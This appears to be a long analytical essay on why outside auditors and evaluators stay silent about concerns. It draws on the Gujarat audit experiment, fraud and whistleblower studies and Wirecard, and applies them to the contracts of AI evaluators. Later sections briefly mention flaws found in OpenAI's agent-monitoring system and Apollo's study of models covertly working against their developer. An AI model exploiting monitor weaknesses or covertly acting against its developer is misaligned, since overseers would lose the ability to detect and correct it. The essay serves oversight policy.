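The best evidence about outsiders who depend on the company they examine comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator for two years to test what would happen if plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

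On paper, the existing rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But a full audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

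The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random and changed four things for those plants:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
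4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers made unannounced back-checks at a sample of these plants too, so Duflo and colleagues could compare what auditors reported under each system with independent measurements.

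#### What the auditors had been reporting

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong in the plants' favor. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

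The reported readings cluster just below the limit, whereas carelessness would have produced errors in both directions. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. In some cases they may not have taken a reading at all, since writing down a plausible figure costs less than measuring at the chimney.

#### What changed

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported that 39% of the treated plants were just under the limit for the same chimney particles, while the back-checks found only 14% there.

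Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported compliance less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The extra income is also unlikely to have made auditors more conscientious in general, because they had that income when they filed reports on their other clients too.

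An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that the treated plants also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of untreated plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This figure depends partly on a few untreated plants with extremely high readings. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme values, although they give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

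The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It took its most severe measures, such as ordering a utility to cut off a plant's power, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Plants had reason to fear an honest audit only if somebody would act on the result. Similarly, an AI evaluator that accurately reports a serious problem may change little if no board or regulator responds.

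#### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment shows its overall effect but not the effect of each part. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would probably fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with back-checks and auditors paid from a central pool. Auditors could also take a higher fee and keep inventing figures if nobody checked the readings.

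When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not assign it at random, so anything else that changed at those plants then could have caused the rise. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks also mattered by themselves. Auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants when engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients among those plants, perhaps because the auditors realised that it could happen again.

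The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that any one of the four changes would work alone. A central fund for AI evaluators, for example, would resemble only one of them if developers still chose who tested their models.

#### What Gujarat says about silence

Diffusion of responsibility cannot explain much of what happened in Gujarat. Each plant had its own auditor, who was responsible for measuring that plant's pollution and reporting it to the regulator. The auditors had no fellow auditor at the same plant to rely on, yet under the old system they often hid violations. Money and the lack of checking seem to have been enough to cause this. Since an auditor working alone can hide a problem, the size of the group may not be the reason when an AI evaluator keeps quiet about a concern that several others have also heard.

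### How a client affects an auditor's judgement

The Gujarat auditors mostly seem to have favoured their clients knowingly, but an auditor can also do so without noticing. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked participants to value a company, some of them acting as an auditor for one side of a sale. The auditors' valuations favoured their client. The bias also appeared in their private judgements, even when they had an incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own figures.

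This matters for unverified concerns because judging whether a claim is plausible is more like valuing a company than reading a pollution meter. An evaluator that has worked with a developer's staff for months may sincerely find an allegation against them hard to believe. Earlier work by Bazerman and others argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment as a test of whether such ties can survive a change in incentives, and much of the false reporting stopped when the incentives changed. But their auditors could measure pollution with an instrument, and a bonus for accuracy will do less to correct a sincere bias where nobody can measure the right answer.

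Back-checks may help with both problems. If someone with no tie to the developer repeats the work, they can expose an honest mistake as well as a lie.

### Organisations with lawyers, contracts and weeks to decide

The students on the intercom had six minutes to report the seizure. Most organisations that hear a concern have weeks to find out who else knows, take legal advice and look for records. The extra time should reduce the confusion that held many of the students back, but it also gives people more opportunities to put off a decision. No student who hadn't reported the seizure within three minutes of its start ever did. An organisation may easily keep delaying in the same way if nobody sets a date for deciding, although a six-minute experiment can't establish that.

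Darley and Latané used a switch on the intercom to keep the listeners from talking to each other. Confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect on evaluators, investors and partners, so in this respect the experiment may fit AI developers better than it fits an emergency on the street. The risks are much less comparable, because a student who reported the seizure risked embarrassment, while an evaluator may lose its access to future models. Since helping carried so little risk in the experiment, the results probably make the number of listeners look more important than it is for outsiders who have a lot to lose.

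Organisations, unlike strangers, can also avoid the problem by making one person responsible for deciding what to do about a concern. But bystander effects can still occur among employees before the concern reaches that person. If four employees of a cloud provider are on a call when an engineer mentions a missing safety test, each may assume that another will tell the legal department. Like the students in the smoke experiment, they can also see that nobody else looks worried.

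The Gujarat experiment is the closest match to AI evaluation, since it involved real firms with contracts, fees and a regulator over two years. It differs in two ways that probably made reform easier. First, the regulator could assign an auditor and require the plant to use it, whereas many AI evaluators work only where a developer invites them. Second, the engineers could measure the same chimney again ten days later. An evaluator may be able to rerun a model's tests if the developer has kept that version and allows access, but it can't use a repeat measurement to check a claim that a manager told staff to leave out a result.

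The experiments also leave out the most important decision about an unverified concern, whether to check it. The students could only report or stay put, and the auditors had a duty to measure even if nobody had complained. To study checking, researchers could give audit firms a complaint about a client that the firms could confirm or refute with further work, tell half of them that another firm had also received it, and record how many in each half asked to see the evidence.

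## Surveys of professionals and records of exposed fraud

Professionals who learn that a colleague is dangerous or that a client is lying have much more to lose than the students in Darley and Latané's experiment. Researchers can't stage these situations, so they ask people what they did or study cases that became public, and both methods tend to miss people who kept quiet.

### Doctors who knew about an unfit colleague

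DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) surveyed US doctors in seven specialties for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible replied. In the previous three years, 309 of them (17%) had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent doctor in their own hospital, group or practice. About two-thirds of the 309 had reported the most recent such colleague to a hospital, professional society or other authority.

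The survey also asked all 309 whether, at any time in those three years, they had failed to report somebody for any of seven reasons. They could choose more than one. These were the five reasons for which the paper gives exact numbers:

| Reason for not reporting | Doctors | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 58 | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 46 | 15% |
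| Fear of retribution | 36 | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 30 | 10% |
| The colleague would be excessively punished | 27 | 9% |

The most common reason for silence was therefore the belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem. The 19% is a share of all doctors who knew about an unfit colleague, including those who had reported one. The share must be higher among doctors who had stayed silent at least once, but it can't be much above 55%, because about 105 doctors had not reported their most recent case and only 58 gave this reason.

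This is the most direct evidence that professionals leave problems to each other, but the answer covers very different situations. A doctor who gave it may have known that the head of department had already started an inquiry, in which case a second report would have added little, or may have assumed without asking that someone was handling the problem. Only a doctor who made that assumption resembles the students on the intercom, and the survey did not ask why the doctors believed someone was handling the problem or whether anyone was. The 10% who said that reporting was not their responsibility come closer to showing a weakened sense of duty, although some of them may have worked in hospitals that assigned reporting to a particular person.

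The survey at least counts fear and futility separately from reliance on others, but its seven reasons do not include doubt about whether the colleague was really unfit or a financial interest in staying silent. Doubt may have mattered a good deal. A comment in NEJM Clinician suggested that some doctors hold back because incompetence is not always clear-cut, and DesRoches and colleagues accept that what one doctor called incompetence may have been a disagreement about a diagnosis.

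Among doctors who knew of an unfit colleague, 76% of those in hospitals reported the most recent one, compared with 44% of those who practised alone or with one partner. The 44% is imprecise because only 63 of the doctors who knew of a case worked in such small practices. The difference is the opposite of what we would expect if doctors with more colleagues simply left reporting to others. Hospitals probably have clearer procedures, and DesRoches and colleagues also suggest that doctors in small practices may depend heavily on referrals and fear losing them. Evaluators depend on developers in much the same way.

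All of these doctors had direct knowledge. People who have only heard a rumour would presumably report less often, and would have better reason not to. More of the doctors probably stayed silent than the survey found, since people tend not to admit such failures.

### Who exposed large frauds

Court records and press archives don't depend on what people admit about themselves. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used them to identify who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case. Since the remaining cases ended without a verdict, some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes.

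Dyck and colleagues credited whoever set events in motion, even when the press called someone else the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower. They then excluded frauds that came out through the companies' own governance, which left 152.

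| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |
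| Commercial and investment banks | 0% |

The percentages of frauds credited to short sellers are partly guesswork, because short sellers rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company had risen unusually high in the three months before the fraud became public.

Auditors, shareholders and banks, the groups that most resemble evaluators, investors and partners, exposed few of the frauds, even though auditors had access to internal records, shareholders had their own money at risk, and banks dealt with these companies regularly. But the table shows only who first exposed each fraud, not how often each group acted on what it knew. Auditors exposed about 16, fewer than journalists did, but they may have suspected 20 or 200. A bank that became suspicious may have quietly turned down the company's business, which, as Dyck and colleagues point out,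 would not appear in these figures.

#### What auditors lost by speaking

Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed it and a normal rate of about 5% at large companies. The client nearly always initiated the change. Dyck and colleagues found no clear evidence that auditors who exposed fraud won more new clients, although auditors whose clients turned out to be fraudulent found it harder to attract new ones. An auditor that discovered a fraud therefore did best if the fraud never came out.

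These numbers come from few cases, but they fit the results of the Gujarat experiment and are good evidence of a conflict of interest. They can't show how many auditors stayed silent because of it, since auditors that said nothing and kept their clients aren't in the data.

Another possible explanation, according to Dyck and colleagues, is that auditors did not think finding fraud was their job. The head of one large accounting firm said in an interview that an audit attests to the accuracy of a company's statements, based on information from the company. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, this belief would keep an auditor passive even if nobody else could act. An AI evaluator that a developer had invited to test a model might similarly decide that a complaint about altered records was outside its task.

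Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before a major US reform in 2002 and 24% afterwards. The reform moved the hiring of auditors from managers to independent directors, and the collapse of Enron's auditor had already frightened the profession. These changes came too close together to tell which of them mattered. But journalists, employees and regulators could still expose fraud after 2002, so the number of other people who could act probably wasn't the main reason auditors had exposed so little before.

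#### What employees lost and gained

Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many others hid their identity. Some employees, however, stood to gain a great deal, because under US law people who expose fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are much more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

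The rewards don't seem to have encouraged baseless accusations, since the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. If the rewards explain why healthcare employees report fraud more often, then some employees in other industries probably know about frauds and keep quiet. The comparison doesn't show why, because a large reward could either outweigh the fear of losing a job or persuade someone who had been counting on a colleague to report the fraud.

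### Frauds that nobody exposed

A list of exposed frauds omits those that stayed hidden and those that a board stopped before they became public. It also omits people who decided that speaking out was too risky. Those who did speak out presumably expected to lose less or gain more than those who stayed silent, so Dyck and colleagues warn that their figures understate how much the average person would lose by speaking out.

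*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), a later paper by the same three economists, uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. About a fifth of large US companies had used Andersen. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find a new auditor, while journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors looked for similar fraud among them. Companies with other auditors faced much less suspicion.

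Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and at 1% of other companies. If both groups had been committing fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then 3% of the other companies must have been committing fraud too. Only a third of them were caught. In general,

share of frauds detected = rate of exposure at other companies / rate of exposure at former Andersen clients

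The actual comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The first cutoff ensured that the scandal could not have deterred the misconduct. The estimated share of misconduct that was detected ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on how misconduct was measured. The best estimate was 33% (95% confidence interval, 24% to 45%). That estimate implies that about 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

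The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, it exaggerates how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for the years before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the rate at which fraud came to light did not differ significantly between the two groups. The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's clients. It probably missed some, in which case less than a third of fraud normally comes out.

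In their earlier paper, the economists argued that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If that is right, then in the roughly two-thirds of frauds that went undetected, several people knew and none succeeded in exposing the fraud. Some will have been accomplices, some will have been afraid, and some may have been waiting for someone else to speak up. Others may have complained to a manager who did nothing. The Andersen comparison can't separate these explanations, because it measures only whether a fraud came out.

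We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the extra detection was due to the new auditors, since so many other people were looking too. By one estimate that Dyck and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the former Andersen clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm with them. But the comparison suggests that people with a strong reason to look can find a good deal of hidden misconduct. There are far too few leading AI developers to make a similar estimate for them.

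### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on a typical case, using interviews and news reports to record what the person knew, whom they told and what happened to them.

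At least 90% of the listed whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. The only two who certainly did not were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric. Two people are too few to support any conclusion about outsiders. The lists may also understate how common outsiders are, since Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure that 62% of whistleblowers in its programme were insiders.

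Half of the 30 first raised their concern inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last attempt, at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker mention a larger study of British whistleblowers that found the same shift. When an employee brings a concern to an outsider, managers may therefore have already dismissed it. The outsider could ask the employee who they have told and what happened, which would also help establish whether anyone else is dealing with the concern.

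Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only cases with clear evidence, and the higher one adds all the unclear cases. At least 20% were unfairly dismissed, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half, although at least 17% ended up better off.

Beri and Baker recorded five things that might have discouraged each person from reporting. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. The other two were legal consequences and harm to the organisation. They did not record whether people believed somebody else would report, so the results don't show whether diffusion of responsibility was present in these cases.

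A larger sample of the same kind would not solve this problem, because everyone in it spoke up despite any reasons they had not to, such as the hope that a colleague would act. The sample can't show how common silence is or what made these people different from those who stayed silent. At least 87% appeared to have moral motives, for example, but colleagues who said nothing may have felt just as strongly and had more to lose financially. Beri and Baker looked for information about such colleagues but found too little to publish as data.

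The retaliation figures have a similar weakness. A dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy, so lists of famous whistleblowers probably include too many people who suffered badly. Employees who raised a concern, got it fixed and went back to work are unlikely to have a Wikipedia entry.

### Wirecard and its auditor

None of these studies follows a single outsider from the first allegation to the end, but the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, is documented well enough to do so. The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In 2019 it reported that staff in Singapore were suspected of falsifying accounts, and it later published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented some of its business with partner companies. Wirecard denied the allegations. Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against Wirecard's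 shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had audited Wirecard for years and approved its 2018 accounts after the Singapore reports had appeared. Much of the company's cash was supposedly in accounts that a trustee managed. An auditor can check such a balance by asking the bank to confirm it directly to the auditor, so that the client can't alter the answer. According to the *Financial Times*, EY went several years without doing this for a bank in Singapore and relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard.

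In late 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another accounting firm, to investigate the allegations. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the disputed business was real, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. That June, two banks in the Philippines told EY that papers showing large balances in Wirecard's name were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY and temporarily restricted the new audits it could take on.

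The belief that refusing would be futile is a poor explanation for EY's earlier approvals, since its refusal in 2020 helped bring the company down almost at once. Reasonable doubt explains why EY might not have believed the newspaper, but not why it didn't ask the bank. The allegation was serious, and this part of it was easy to check. Like the auditors in the American fraud records, EY also had a client to lose, although these events don't prove that the fee affected its judgement.

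Diffusion of responsibility is harder to assess. EY was the company's only statutory auditor, so it could not have expected another firm to do the annual audit. The regulator's treatment of the journalists as suspects may still have reassured EY, and by late 2019 EY knew that KPMG was investigating. Finding out whether either fact influenced EY would require reading what its staff wrote to each other when they decided which documents to accept.

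## What evaluators' contracts let them ask, learn and publish

An AI evaluator rarely has an outside source to check a concern with, because the developer holds nearly all the records. Wirecard's auditor, by contrast, could have asked a bank directly whether the company's money existed. The evaluator's contract settles which records it may see, which employees it may talk to and what it may publish, usually before anyone knows what concerns it will hear. Few of these contracts are public, so outsiders know them mostly from what the parties choose to describe.

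### Early tests that were not audits

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It later corrected the impression that it had audited the models, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. It said it had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect whether the companies released the models. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its release document for GPT-4 that the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, could not train the model further on particular tasks and did not test the released version.

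If an employee had told a METR researcher about a hidden problem in those years, METR's agreements would have given the researcher no right to report it to anyone but the company. The mistaken belief that METR was an auditor could have made matters worse, because an investor who heard about the same problem might have left METR to deal with it. METR corrected that belief, which gave other people less reason to rely on METR.

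Evaluators have since gained better access to models, but their freedom to publish has not improved as much. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI states that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

### A review that OpenAI had to approve

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to train it to be dangerous, to see how far a malicious user might get. In October 2025 METR published a review of how OpenAI had run these experiments. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* calls this kind of work a methodology review. METR disclosed at the top of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text.

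OpenAI also set the scope. It would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, helped measure the model's dangerous abilities, and were feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model's abilities are high enough to trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

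According to METR, OpenAI's review of the post led to one material edit but did not change METR's conclusions. METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential. The deleted passage was about the criteria, the one urgent matter that METR thought was unresolved. OpenAI's reason may well have been sincere, since most companies keep drafts private. But readers can't find out whether OpenAI changed its account of the criteria before publication, and they know about the deletion only because METR was able to disclose it.

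### How METR restricts its own staff

Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. The policy METR described in February 2026 sorts information into six levels. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know whose it is, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff use mock conversations to practise deflecting sensitive questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

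METR's staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers. They can make specific points that public evidence supports, such as that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. METR also warns them that even confirming they don't have access to something reveals information.

An investor who asks a METR researcher about a rumour should therefore get much the same answer whether METR has never heard it, has dismissed it or is looking into it. This protects the access that METR's work depends on, but it also means that the investor can't treat METR's apparent lack of concern as evidence about the rumour.

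The separation between projects could also keep colleagues from sharing what they hear, so two researchers who had each heard half of an allegation about the same developer might never realise it. METR has published only an outline of the policy, which covers leaks and security breaches but not what a researcher should do after hearing an allegation.

### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities.

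OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary because they had agreed to release nothing more detailed. OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

A company has good reason to keep the details of a security weakness private, at least until the weakness is fixed. It has much less reason to hide that it removed something, since noting the removal would hardly help an attacker. Without such notes, readers can't tell whether the evaluators never found a problem or OpenAI cut it. The evaluators saw far more of OpenAI's systems than METR did for the gpt-oss review, but in this respect they could tell the public less.

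OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses. The evaluators had not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards. That may be true, but an evaluator whose access ends before the repairs are finished can't confirm them unless the developer renews that access.

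The visit also gave employees little opportunity to raise a concern. There were only two visitors, each with an escort, and they were there for three weeks. An employee who wanted to speak to them privately would probably have had to contact them outside work.

### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". It also published principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

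The contracts were harder to agree on. Two people whom Reuters did not name said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter.

The companies feared that an evaluator's staff could take trade secrets to a competitor. The fear is reasonable, because an embedded assessor may learn how a developer trains its models, and some evaluators work with several developers. Reuters noted that technology companies typically forbid the firms they work with to share such information. One proposal was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time.

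Trade secrets and safety evidence overlap, another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Details of how a developer trained a model may be valuable to a competitor and also be the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. So a company that redacts only genuine secrets can still remove the proof of a safety problem.

Both proposals would also make it harder for employees to raise concerns with an evaluator and for the evaluator to pass them on. Few employees will criticise their employer in front of a colleague whose job is to watch the evaluators. An evaluator that can work inside only one developer at a time has more to lose if that developer drops it, whereas the American auditors who lost a client after exposing a fraud usually had others. It also can't compare what it hears at two companies.

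Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to say it had sought significant control in all of its discussions with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. In the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this, at least not without OpenAI's agreement.

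A developer's right to redact confidential information may not differ much from a right to approve publication if the developer also decides what is confidential. Reuters saw one contract that lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A fair test is whether anyone else can overrule the developer when the two sides disagree about what is confidential.

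### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest, publication, and conversations with employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that leading AI executives signed in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but, as Reuters noted, does not specify how evaluators should carry it out.

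METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this task was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

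Apollo and Transluce have given more detail about their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six and says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work is an essential part of the pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

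| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | How good are OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment? |
| Public reports | Two | One, covering released models only |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
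| What the evaluator may say about redactions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about unreleased models. If it finds something alarming in one, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will learn of it, because the committee receives the unredacted report. This is better than reporting only to the staff who arranged the visit. But Transluce could not tell the public what the problem was, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether the committee had dealt with it.

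### An allegation under Apollo's terms

Suppose that the employee who believes OpenAI never ran a safety test on the final version of a model takes the story to Apollo. (The allegation is still hypothetical, but the terms are real.)

If the employee is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee may already have disclosed the problem by then, since "we never ran that test on the final model" takes only a few seconds to say. Apollo could wait and ask OpenAI to approve the employee as a contact, but naming one person would draw attention to them. Asking for everyone who worked on the test would draw less attention to the employee.

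Even if the conversation goes ahead and Apollo finds the story plausible, it can't publish anything based on the conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

#### What a refusal would mean

How much Apollo can learn from a refusal depends on what it asked OpenAI to attest. If Apollo asks OpenAI to state that it did *not* run the test on the final version, OpenAI will have to refuse if it did run the test, and may also refuse if it didn't and admitting this would be embarrassing. Apollo would therefore learn little from a refusal. It would learn more by asking OpenAI to state that it *did* run the test, because OpenAI should usually be willing to sign if that is true.

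Suppose, using invented numbers, that Apollo thinks there is a 20% chance the employee is right. It expects OpenAI to refuse to sign the reassuring statement 80% of the time if the employee is right and 20% of the time if not. A refusal then raises the chance that the employee is right to 50%, and a signature lowers it to about 6%. But if OpenAI's lawyers refuse 80% of such requests regardless of the facts, a refusal leaves the chance at 20%. Readers of Apollo's report would therefore need to know how often OpenAI refuses such requests in general to interpret a single refusal.

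They would also need to know what Apollo had asked. Writing only that "OpenAI declined to provide one attestation" would alarm nobody, but naming the test would come close to publishing the allegation. The terms thezvi quotes don't make clear how specific Apollo can be.

A signed statement from OpenAI would still not be verification, because OpenAI is the company the employee accused. Wirecard also gave documents to its auditor, EY, while it was committing fraud. But a formal statement about a particular fact is worth more than a spokesperson's general reassurance, because OpenAI would have to answer for it if it were false.

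#### Confirming the story without OpenAI's word

Apollo's other option is to look for the evidence itself, in this example the test logs. According to UA.News, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. The four claims it is assessing all concern models that covertly work against their developer. A test of whether a model would help plan a cyberattack seems to fall outside them, so OpenAI could probably withhold the logs without breaking the agreement.

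Apollo would be in a stronger position if the missing test had been for covert behaviour. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, but it may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo could also run the missing test itself if it had access to the final model. The result might show whether the model was dangerous, which is arguably more important, but not whether OpenAI had misdescribed its own testing.

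#### The case for the rule

The attestation rule lets employees talk more freely, because a careless remark can't end up in a public report, and it keeps mistaken allegations private. It resembles good practice in journalism, where a reporter treats a tip as a reason to look for evidence.

The rule's weakness is that OpenAI has a lot of control over both ways of confirming an allegation. A reporter who gets a tip can look for a second source anywhere, but Apollo must choose its second source from OpenAI's list and can use only the documents OpenAI agrees to share. The rule would be much easier to defend if Apollo had a right to the records needed to settle an allegation.

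As thezvi quotes it, the rule covers only publication, so it doesn't by itself stop Apollo from raising the allegation privately with OpenAI's managers. The other assessors may work under a similar rule, since OpenAI's general protocols include the heading "employee discussions and attestation".

### Who pays and who chooses

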